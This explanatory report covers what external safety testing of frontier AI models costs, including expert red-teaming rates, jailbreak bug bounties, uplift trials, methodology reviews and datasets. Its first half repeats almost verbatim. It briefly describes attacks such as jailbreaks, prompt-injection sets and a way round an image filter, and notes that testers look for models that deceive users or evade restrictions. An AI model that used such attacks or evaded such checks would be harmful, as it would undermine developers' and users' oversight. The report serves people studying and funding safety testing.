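# The cost of external safety testing for AI developers

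## What is external safety testing, and what has to be paid for?

External safety testing is the examination of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, by people who do not work for the model's developer, the company that trained it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. External testers, also called evaluators, assessors or third parties, include nonprofit research groups, security firms, academics, individual specialists and government institutes. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or evading restrictions. Developers often summarise the results in a system card, the report they publish with a new model.

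External safety testing is new and largely voluntary. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside testers for its major releases to 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. By autumn 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

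### Why developers ask outsiders, and when

A developer tests its own models first, and its staff know those models better than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in the result. The NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications policy, judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. It also acknowledged that a firm under pressure to open its internal tests to scrutiny may examine itself less rigorously. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

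External testing can give a developer expertise as well as independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes three purposes of external testing: checking the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same question, and filling gaps in the developer's expertise. The Forum says one advantage is that developers don't need to keep large permanent teams for every kind of risk. A company that needs a virologist for two weeks before each release can hire one for just those weeks, so some of its spending on outsiders replaces payroll costs.

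Outside testing can happen at almost any point in a model's life, and the timing affects what a developer gets for its money. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Testing an early version without safeguards reveals the model's underlying capabilities, but later training may make the findings obsolete. Testing a version close to release gives a better picture of what customers will use but leaves less time to fix problems. Testing after release covers the real product with all its monitoring in place, but the public already has access to it. Developers often combine stages. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR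 that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

### The kinds of work

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI divides its third-party assessments into three forms: independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent capability evaluation, outsiders use their own tests to find out what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' biological abilities, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filter switched off. It ran its question sets and some longer practical tasks, and compared the scores with those of other models and human experts. Much of this work relies on evaluation datasets, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers.

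In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field, rather than a fixed test, and rate how much it helps. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to work through scenarios they devised themselves, using a version of each model trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts then scored how useful the model's guidance would be to someone with their expertise and to a novice.

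Methodology review needs the least computing of the three. The outsiders examine how the developer tested and whether its conclusions follow, without running the tests again. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 with open weights, which means that anyone can download and retrain them. Because an attacker might retrain the larger model for biological or computer attacks, OpenAI did the retraining itself to see how far it would get. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology problems and hacking exercises. The paper assumes an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, which is not a disclosed price for the tests.

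OpenAI said it did not ask outsiders to repeat the exercise because experiments on this scale needed infrastructure and technical skill that few organisations have outside the major AI companies. An outside attempt would probably have fallen short of the worst case it was meant to find. The company instead recruited reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Over several weeks they read a draft of the paper, spent an hour questioning the researchers who wrote it, and saw unpublished details of the training data and test set-up. They made 22 recommendations. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, the company added a test of whether the model could find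 errors in laboratory procedures and updated a virology test that had gone out of date.

Having outsiders review the methodology for gpt-oss, rather than repeat the retraining, made external testing considerably cheaper. OpenAI had to pay for the retraining anyway, and the reviewers added reading time but no second computing bill. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a methodology review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. SecureBio partly closed that gap by working with OpenAI to run four of SecureBio's own test sets on the retrained model.

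Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of DALL-E found they could get round the block on sexual images by asking for things that look similar, and that OpenAI strengthened the block before release. OpenAI does not include red teaming in its three forms of third-party assessment, though other organisations often count it as third-party testing. Because companies draw the line between red teaming and assessment differently, two developers' spending on "third-party assessment" may not cover the same work.

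A bug bounty opens the same search for flaws to more people. The developer offers a reward for a specified kind of flaw, such as a fixed sum for a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question on a list of forbidden ones. Software companies have long used such schemes. If nobody succeeds, the developer pays no reward, but its staff still have to read and check the submissions.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Suppose sixty volunteers with no laboratory training each write a plan for a routine experiment, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' average marks is the uplift. An uplift study measures this difference, while expert probing gives only an opinion about it. The study costs more because the organisers need participants as well as specialists to mark the work,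 and they need enough participants to tell a real effect from chance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sets this last requirement for tests that simulate a threat.

The newest arrangement is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its unreleased models, records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's evaluators are meant to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said many details were still undecided.

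### Five parts of the bill

All these kinds of work draw on the same five cost items, in very different proportions.

| Part | What it covers | When it falls due | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | Hours spent designing tests, attacking models, grading answers and writing reports | For each assessment | Cash, or time that a donor or government funds |
| Datasets | Writing and checking questions, tasks and scoring rules | Mostly once, then again when the set wears out | Cash |
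| Computing | Running the model on the tests | For every run | Free or prepaid use of the model |
| Hosting the outsiders | Secure access, special model versions, legal work, staff who answer questions | Partly once, partly for each assessment | The developer's own staff time |
| Delay | Income or market position lost because a model comes out later | Only if testing holds up the release | Lost income, with no invoice |

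One-off and repeated costs are not always easy to separate, because the results of one round of testing can be reused. Ahmad and colleagues call red teaming by human experts "resource intensive" in both time and money, and recommend turning its findings into automated tests that a developer can rerun quickly and cheaply. The security firm Gray Swan did something similar for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testing the model against 1,810 attacks selected from its red-teaming contests earlier that year. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. Once such a set exists, running it on the next model mainly requires computing power.

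However, datasets have to be replaced with harder ones once they are saturated, meaning that models score so high on them that the scores no longer tell the models apart. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that its recent models had saturated its standard test for disallowed content, and that it had built a more difficult replacement. Computing costs recur more often than dataset costs. An evaluator that receives several checkpoints of one model may run the same tests on each, and every rollout (a model's complete attempt at one task) uses computing time. Models now work through long tasks with software tools, so a single rollout can involve many steps, whereas an older test needed one answer.

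The cost of hosting external testers is often hard to separate from a developer's general overheads. Its staff have to arrange secure access to an unreleased model, draw up confidentiality agreements and read the evaluators' drafts before publication. Testers may also want a version without safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues note that such a version does not always exist, in which case engineers have to prepare one. The cost of delay is even harder to estimate. Ten days of outside testing add no delay if they run alongside two weeks of the developer's own checks, but they can be expensive if everything else is ready and a competitor is about to launch.

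### Who bears the cost

Much of the payment is not in cash. OpenAI offers its assessors direct payment, API credits (free or prepaid use of its models) or both, though some assessors decline. If a developer gave an evaluator credits with a list price of $100,000, the evaluator would save up to that amount, but the developer would bear only the cost of running the computers and the loss of any sales it could have made with the same capacity. The list price therefore overstates the developer's expense when the model sells at a profit and the company has spare computing capacity.

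Developers do not always pay for external safety testing. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of running an assessment but accepts no funding for other assessments, according to its account of its principles and practices for model assessment.

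## What is external safety testing, and what has to be paid for?

External safety testing is the examination of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trained it. The developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. External testers, also called evaluators, assessors or third parties, include nonprofit research groups, security firms, academics, individual specialists and government institutes. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or evading restrictions. Developers often summarise the results in a system card, the report they publish with a new model.

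The practice is young and largely voluntary. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that by autumn 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

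### Why developers ask outsiders, and when

A developer tests its own models first. Its staff know those models better than any outsider can, but they also have a stake in the result. The NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications policy, judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations may be more forgiving than outsiders when they evaluate themselves. It also acknowledged that a firm under pressure to open its internal tests to scrutiny may examine itself less rigorously. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

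External testing gives developers more than independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes three uses: checking the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same question, and filling gaps in the developer's expertise. The Forum sees an advantage in the third use, because developers need not keep large permanent teams for every kind of risk. A company that needs a virologist for two weeks before each release, for example, can hire one for just that time, so some of what it spends on outsiders replaces payroll costs.

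Outside testing can happen at almost any point in a model's life, and the timing determines what the money buys. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs between stages. Testing an early version without safeguards reveals the model's underlying capabilities, but later training may make the findings obsolete. Testing a version close to release gives a better picture of what customers will use but leaves less time to fix problems. Testing after release covers the real product with all its monitoring in place, but by then the public has access to it too. Developers often combine stages. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR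 that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

### The kinds of work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides its third-party assessments into three forms: independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent capability evaluation, outsiders use their own tests to find out what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' biological abilities, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filter switched off. It ran its question sets and some longer practical tasks, then compared the scores with those of other models and human experts. Much of this work relies on evaluation datasets, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers.

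In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field, with no fixed test, and rate how much it helps. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to work through scenarios they devised themselves, using a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts then scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice.

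In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer tested and whether its conclusions follow. They do not rerun the tests, so the review needs hardly any computing. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI was worried that an attacker would retrain the larger model for biological or computer attacks, so it did the retraining itself to see how capable the model would become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it further on biology problems and hacking exercises. The paper assumes an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but that figure is not a disclosed price for the tests.

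OpenAI said it did not ask outsiders to repeat the exercise because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and technical skill for experiments on this scale. An outside attempt would probably have fallen short of the worst case that OpenAI wanted to measure. The company instead recruited SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own) to review its work. The review took several weeks. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The changes included a new test of whether the model could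 find errors in laboratory procedures and an update to an outdated virology test.

Choosing a methodology review made testing much cheaper. OpenAI had to pay for the retraining anyway, and the outside reviewers added reading time but no second computing bill. However, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a methodology review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. SecureBio and OpenAI partly addressed this for gpt-oss by running four of SecureBio's test sets on the retrained model.

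OpenAI does not include red teaming in its three forms of third-party assessment, but the Frontier Model Forum counts adversarial testing as third-party assessment. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of DALL-E could get round its block on sexual images by asking for things that look similar, and that OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Because organisations define "third-party assessment" differently, two developers' spending on it may not cover the same work.

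A bug bounty, an idea from software security, opens the search for flaws to a wider public. The developer offers a reward for flaws of a stated kind, such as a fixed sum for one prompt that gets a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. If nobody succeeds, the developer pays no reward, but its staff still have to read and check the submissions.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Suppose sixty volunteers with no laboratory training each write a plan for a routine experiment, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' average marks is the uplift. An uplift study measures this difference, while experts who probe the model give an opinion about it. The study tends to cost more than expert probing because the organisers need participants as well as specialists to mark the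 work. They also need enough participants to tell a real effect from chance, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) requires of tests that simulate a threat.

The newest arrangement is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its unreleased models, records and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic plans to give Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still undecided.

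### Five parts of the bill

All these kinds of work draw on the same five cost items, in very different proportions.

| Part | What it covers | When it falls due | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | Hours spent designing tests, attacking models, grading answers and writing reports | For each assessment | Cash, or time that a donor or government funds |
| Datasets | Writing and checking questions, tasks and scoring rules | Mostly once, then again when the set wears out | Cash |
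| Computing | Running the model on the tests | For every run | Often free or prepaid use of the model |
| Hosting the outsiders | Secure access, special model versions, legal work, staff who answer questions | Partly once, partly for each assessment | The developer's own staff time |
| Delay | Income or market position lost because a model comes out later | Only if testing holds up the release | Lost income, with no invoice |

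The line between one-off and repeated costs is not always clear, because some tests can be reused. Ahmad and colleagues call red teaming by human experts "resource intensive" in both time and money, and recommend turning its findings into automated tests that a developer can rerun quickly and cheaply. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the red-teaming firm Gray Swan tested the model against 1,810 attacks selected from its testing arenas earlier in the year. Each attack was an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working. Once such a set exists, testing the next model mainly requires computing power.

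However, somebody must write a harder dataset once models saturate the existing one, meaning they score so high that it no longer tells them apart. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that its recent models had saturated its standard test for disallowed content, and that it had built a harder replacement. Computing costs recur more often than dataset costs. An evaluator that receives several checkpoints of one model may run the same tests on each, and every rollout (one complete attempt by a model at one task) uses computing time. Models now work through long tasks with software tools, so a single rollout can involve many steps where an older test needed one answer.

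Developers tend to count the cost of hosting external testers as general overhead. Their staff have to arrange secure access to an unreleased model, draw up confidentiality agreements and read the evaluators' drafts before publication. Testers may also want a version without safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues note that such a version does not always exist, in which case engineers have to prepare one. The cost of delay is even harder to estimate because it depends on what else is holding up the launch. Ten days of outside testing add no delay if the developer's own checks take two weeks and run at the same time, but they can be expensive if everything else is ready and a competitor is about to launch.

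### Who bears the cost

Much of the payment is not in cash. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation as direct payment, API credits (free or prepaid use of its models) or both, and some decline it. If a developer gave an evaluator credits with a list price of $100,000, for example, the evaluator would save up to $100,000, but the developer would give up only the cost of running the computers, plus any sales it could have made with the same capacity. The list price overstates the developer's expense whenever the model sells at a profit and the company has spare computing capacity.

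Developers do not pay for everything. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of running an assessment but accepts no funding for other assessments, so its other backers pay for those. Donors also pay for work on tests before any developer uses them. The foundation Open Philanthropy, for example, has invited applications for grants to improve capability evaluations. Governments pay through their own testing institutes and through contracts. SecureBio belongs to a group that won a European Commission tender to develop and supply evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks over three years. The full cost of testing a model can therefore be much higher than the amount its developer reports spending, since a foundation or government may have paid the rest.

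### What evidence exists

Contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly confidential. OpenAI has published excerpts from its own, and one requires evaluators to keep "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" secret. An evaluator bound by that wording could not publish its fee without permission. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years for information that is not a trade secret, so evaluators could in principle publish some old fees.

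Public documents describe the work of testing more fully than its cost. System cards and similar model reports describe methods and results in varying detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the fuller ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to see what developers include and omit. Evaluators' own reports add the dates of access and any funding from the developer. SecureBio, for instance, disclosed that it had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. Other sources include public tenders, grant announcements, advertised rates of pay, company statements about planned spending, and research papers that record how many people or rollouts a test needed.

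Some figures from such sources are more reliable than others. A disclosed price is a sum that a buyer, seller or funder has published for a particular piece of work. An estimate multiplies known quantities by likely rates, such as the hours in a methodology review by a consultant's usual hourly fee, and either number can be wrong. An illustration, like the $100,000 of credits above, uses made-up numbers to show how a cost works and is not evidence of what anyone paid.

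## How much do outside experts cost?

Outside experts earn roughly $65 to $250 an hour for testing AI models, depending mainly on their field. A red-teaming campaign with a few dozen specialists therefore costs a developer tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars in pay, on top of its own staff's time. Uplift studies can cost far more. The largest public one done in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million.

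### Hourly rates

The most recent evidence on pay comes from job advertisements. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, publishes the hourly rates it offers contractors. Its *Biology Expert (PhD)* requires a finished or ongoing doctorate, and the work is to write difficult prompts and judge how a model handles sensitive topics. *AI Safety Red Teamer* requires five years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity or investigative journalism. *Physician (Generalist)* is for doctors, who may grade a model's diagnostic reasoning. *Cybersecurity Research Expert* offers the highest rate and is for people who have, for example, discovered flaws in widely used software or competed for a top team in hacking contests.

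Suppose a developer hires 20 experts for 40 hours each, or 800 hours in all. Their pay would come to $80,000 at $100 an hour and $160,000 at $200, before any coordination costs. The table replaces these round rates with the ones Mercor advertised in 2026, but the numbers of experts and hours are still hypothetical.

| Expert | Advertised pay per hour | Pay for 800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | $65–$70 | $52,000–$56,000 |
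| AI safety red teamer | $70–$84 | $56,000–$67,200 |
| Physician | $115–$150 | $92,000–$120,000 |
| Security researcher | $200–$250 | $160,000–$200,000 |

These rates are only a guide. Another version of Mercor's biologist advertisement offers $70 to $105 an hour, and Mercor's *Medical Expert* offers physicians $130 to $180 for AI training and evaluation in general, which may include safety. Another recruiter, Outlier AI, offers up to $120 an hour in *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026). These figures are what the expert receives. A developer that hires through a recruiter also pays the recruiter's margin, which the advertisements do not give.

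Some experts earn a fixed price per task. In an advertisement on Job Bank, the Canadian government's employment site, Mercor offers cybersecurity experts $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task. At $200 to $250 an hour, that would pay for about 7 to 11 hours. If a task takes longer, the expert earns less per hour.

Figures for whole campaigns are older. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, collects several. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Each spent 10 to 40 hours, reportedly for about $100 an hour. That works out to 500 to 2,000 hours and an estimated total of $50,000 to $200,000. Meta used 350 people, including about 20 employees, to red team its Llama 2 model. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, people who take small jobs online, at $15 to $20 an hour, and took eight months to collect nearly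 40,000 prompts from them.

Cheap general labour has probably become less useful since then. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, because it becomes harder to judge how dangerous an answer is, and more effort to get past stronger safeguards. These changes make a campaign more expensive by raising both the hourly rate and the number of hours.

### A red-teaming campaign, step by step

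Much of the work in a campaign happens before and after the experts attack the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organises it.

The developer's staff first decide what they want to learn and which kind of attacker worries them, then choose experts to match. OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The hourly rate depends largely on which experts the staff choose, while the planning takes mostly staff time. Staff then decide which version of the model the experts will use, and engineers set up access to it.

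Next, staff write instructions that describe the model and its safeguards, list the risks to focus on and explain how to record findings. They also choose an interface. An API, which lets other software connect to the model, allows testers with programming skills to run many attacks automatically. A purpose-built platform can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, so testers can compare them faster. Staff time spent on the interface can therefore save expert hours later.

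Experts spend their paid hours mainly on testing the model and writing up what they find. They devise prompts, read the answers and change their approach when something looks promising. For each finding, they typically record the exchange, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Findings take longer to document when they come from a long conversation or from a model that uses other software.

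The developer's staff then decide whether each example in the findings breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. OpenAI built automated tests for DALL-E 3 by taking prompts from its red teamers and having GPT-4 generate many more like them.

Testers who spend their days reading disturbing material also need support. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources as well as fair pay. One interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. If that is typical, a developer may do better to hire 40 people for 20 hours each than 20 people for 40 hours each, although it would have to recruit and instruct twice as many people.

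Ofcom used a fictional case to estimate the labour for a complete exercise. A social media company popular with children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, so it tests whether the chatbot will generate content that encourages eating disorders. The company assembles a team of 12: an AI specialist, ten technologists and an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders.

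| Stage | Total person-days | Outside specialist's days |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 10 | 5 |
| Set objectives | 12 | 6 |
| Develop scenarios | 21 | 7 |
| Run the attacks | 55 | 0 |
| Analyse the results | 30 | 10 |
| Write the report | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 143 | 33 |

Running the attacks takes 55 of the 143 days, even though the team uses a language model to expand its handwritten prompts to 10,000. The outside specialist works for 33 days, only on the planning, analysis and report. At eight hours a day and Mercor's rate for red teamers, that would cost about $18,000 to $22,000. The company's own staff work the other 110 days, so the specialist's invoice would cover less than a quarter of the labour.

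Ofcom's team spends 1.6 days on planning, analysis and writing for every day of attacks. At that ratio, the 800 hours of testing in the earlier illustration would need another 1,280 hours of such work. That is probably too high for a large campaign, because planning for 20 testers does not take twice as long as planning for ten. Ofcom also assumes that the company has never done this kind of exercise, and expects repeats to be cheaper. But its example covers only one type of harm, and a frontier developer has to examine many. The estimate also excludes computing, which Ofcom considers a minor expense for most companies, and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds.

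### Paying for results

A bug bounty pays for success instead of time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single prompt had to make the model answer all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI can also make smaller awards for partial success.

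Anthropic has raised its rewards too. An earlier programme offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards the company had not yet released. In 2025 it announced a similar programme in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, with a maximum reward of $25,000 according to C# Corner, a website for software developers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an ongoing version for models already in use, run through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties.

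Bounties can attract a lot of work for little money. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's figures for a two-month programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the company's safeguards. The reward for a universal jailbreak was up to $15,000. One full reward comes to at most $5 per hour of effort, whereas 3,000 hours at Mercor's red-teamer rate would cost $210,000 to $252,000.

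HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge with eight levels that Anthropic held later. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with different jailbreaks. The challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000, or about $162 per participant. Anthropic paid $25,000 more than the two first prizes combined because it also rewarded other successful teams.

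Bounties cost less, but they give developers less control. A developer can tell hired experts which risks to examine and for how long, but bounty hunters choose how hard to try. If nobody claims a reward, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have found better-paid work. A security researcher on Mercor's top rates could earn $50,000 in 200 to 250 hours, with no risk of going unpaid. As safeguards improve and the chance of winning falls, developers will probably have to offer more to attract the same people.

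Checking submissions can also take up expensive staff time. OpenAI's job advertisement for a cybersecurity red-team specialist lists work on its safety bounty among the duties, particularly for reports that need specialist knowledge.

A prize contest sets aside a fixed sum for the best entries. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss, held on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The same money would pay for nearly 6,000 hours of red teaming at $84 an hour. Because gpt-oss has open weights, entrants could run it on their own computers, so OpenAI did not have to arrange secure access.

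### Why uplift studies cost so much

An uplift study needs many participants, and the organisers have to control which resources each one can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

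AI made no clear difference to the main result, with 5.2% of the AI group completing the three core tasks compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

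The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), and took a team of four more than a year. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. The whole budget comes to roughly $84 per participant-hour, which is about the top of Mercor's pay range for a red teamer. The trial was expensive mainly because it needed 28 times as many hours as the 800-hour campaign in the earlier illustration.

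Participants' wages were probably a minor part of the budget. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. If they earned $20 an hour, their wages would have come to about $450,000, less than a quarter of the total. The rest had to cover a secure laboratory, its supplies, the team's work and the measures that made the comparison fair.

Those measures took a lot of organising. Active Site kept the two groups in separate rooms and gave everyone a laptop and a phone. It blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups. Two coordinators collected samples from both groups and mixed them so that assessors could not tell who had used AI. An ethics board approved the trial, and participants completed safety training before starting. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national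 security advised on the design and considered whether it was safe to publish the results.

Even at this scale, the trial was too small to settle its main question. The researchers chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

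The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance. With the internet group's 6.6% success rate as the baseline, the standard formula for comparing two percentages gives roughly 56 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 per group to detect a doubling. A developer that only needs to rule out very large effects can therefore run a much cheaper study.

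Many published studies have been small. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI study with 100 participants in four groups, an Anthropic study with 30 participants in groups of ten, and another Anthropic study with 24 in groups of eight. They consider such samples inadequate.

Specialist participants are harder to recruit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running one. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. One interviewee, who was studying legal work, used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive, which made the results a weaker guide to what lawyers would do with the same tools.

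The interviewees also described problems that get worse as a study goes on. Participants in the control group may secretly use AI, which is much easier to obtain than an experimental drug in a medical trial. A developer may update the model halfway through, so early and late participants use different versions. Rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running.

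Repeating an uplift study is expensive too, because it needs new participants, whereas a developer can run an old set of test questions on a new model. METR nevertheless argues that cost is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can organise such trials. It points out that one biology dataset, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million, more than the Active Site trial. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model to it is fairly cheap. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, possibly with pooled funding from AI companies, and dataset tests for models released in between.

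Studies done on computers avoid the cost of a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a science background for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience for longer computer tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Access to AI helped them substantially, while the result from Active Site's laboratory was unclear. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer that ran only the cheaper, computer-based kind would not learn whether beginners could do the same work in a laboratory.

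Researchers have suggested several ways to reduce these costs. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that organisations could share a library of tasks so that each team doesn't have to design its own. One also suggested taking advantage of gradual product launches. If a company gives some users a new model before others for purely practical reasons, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting anyone. This would work better for studying ordinary uses than dangerous laboratory skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past studies to work out how scores on cheap automated tests relate to uplift. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and pay for a human trial only as an occasional check or when the estimate crosses a danger threshold. The method would first need enough good human studies to establish that relationship.

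## How much does a specialised test dataset cost to build?

Specialised test datasets cost from about $200,000 to $3 million to build, judging by the few totals that builders and funders have published. Experts do most of the work, which includes taking the test themselves to provide a human score for comparison. A developer can reuse the finished dataset on later models, so the cost per model depends on how long the questions stay difficult and secret.

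### From draft question to finished test

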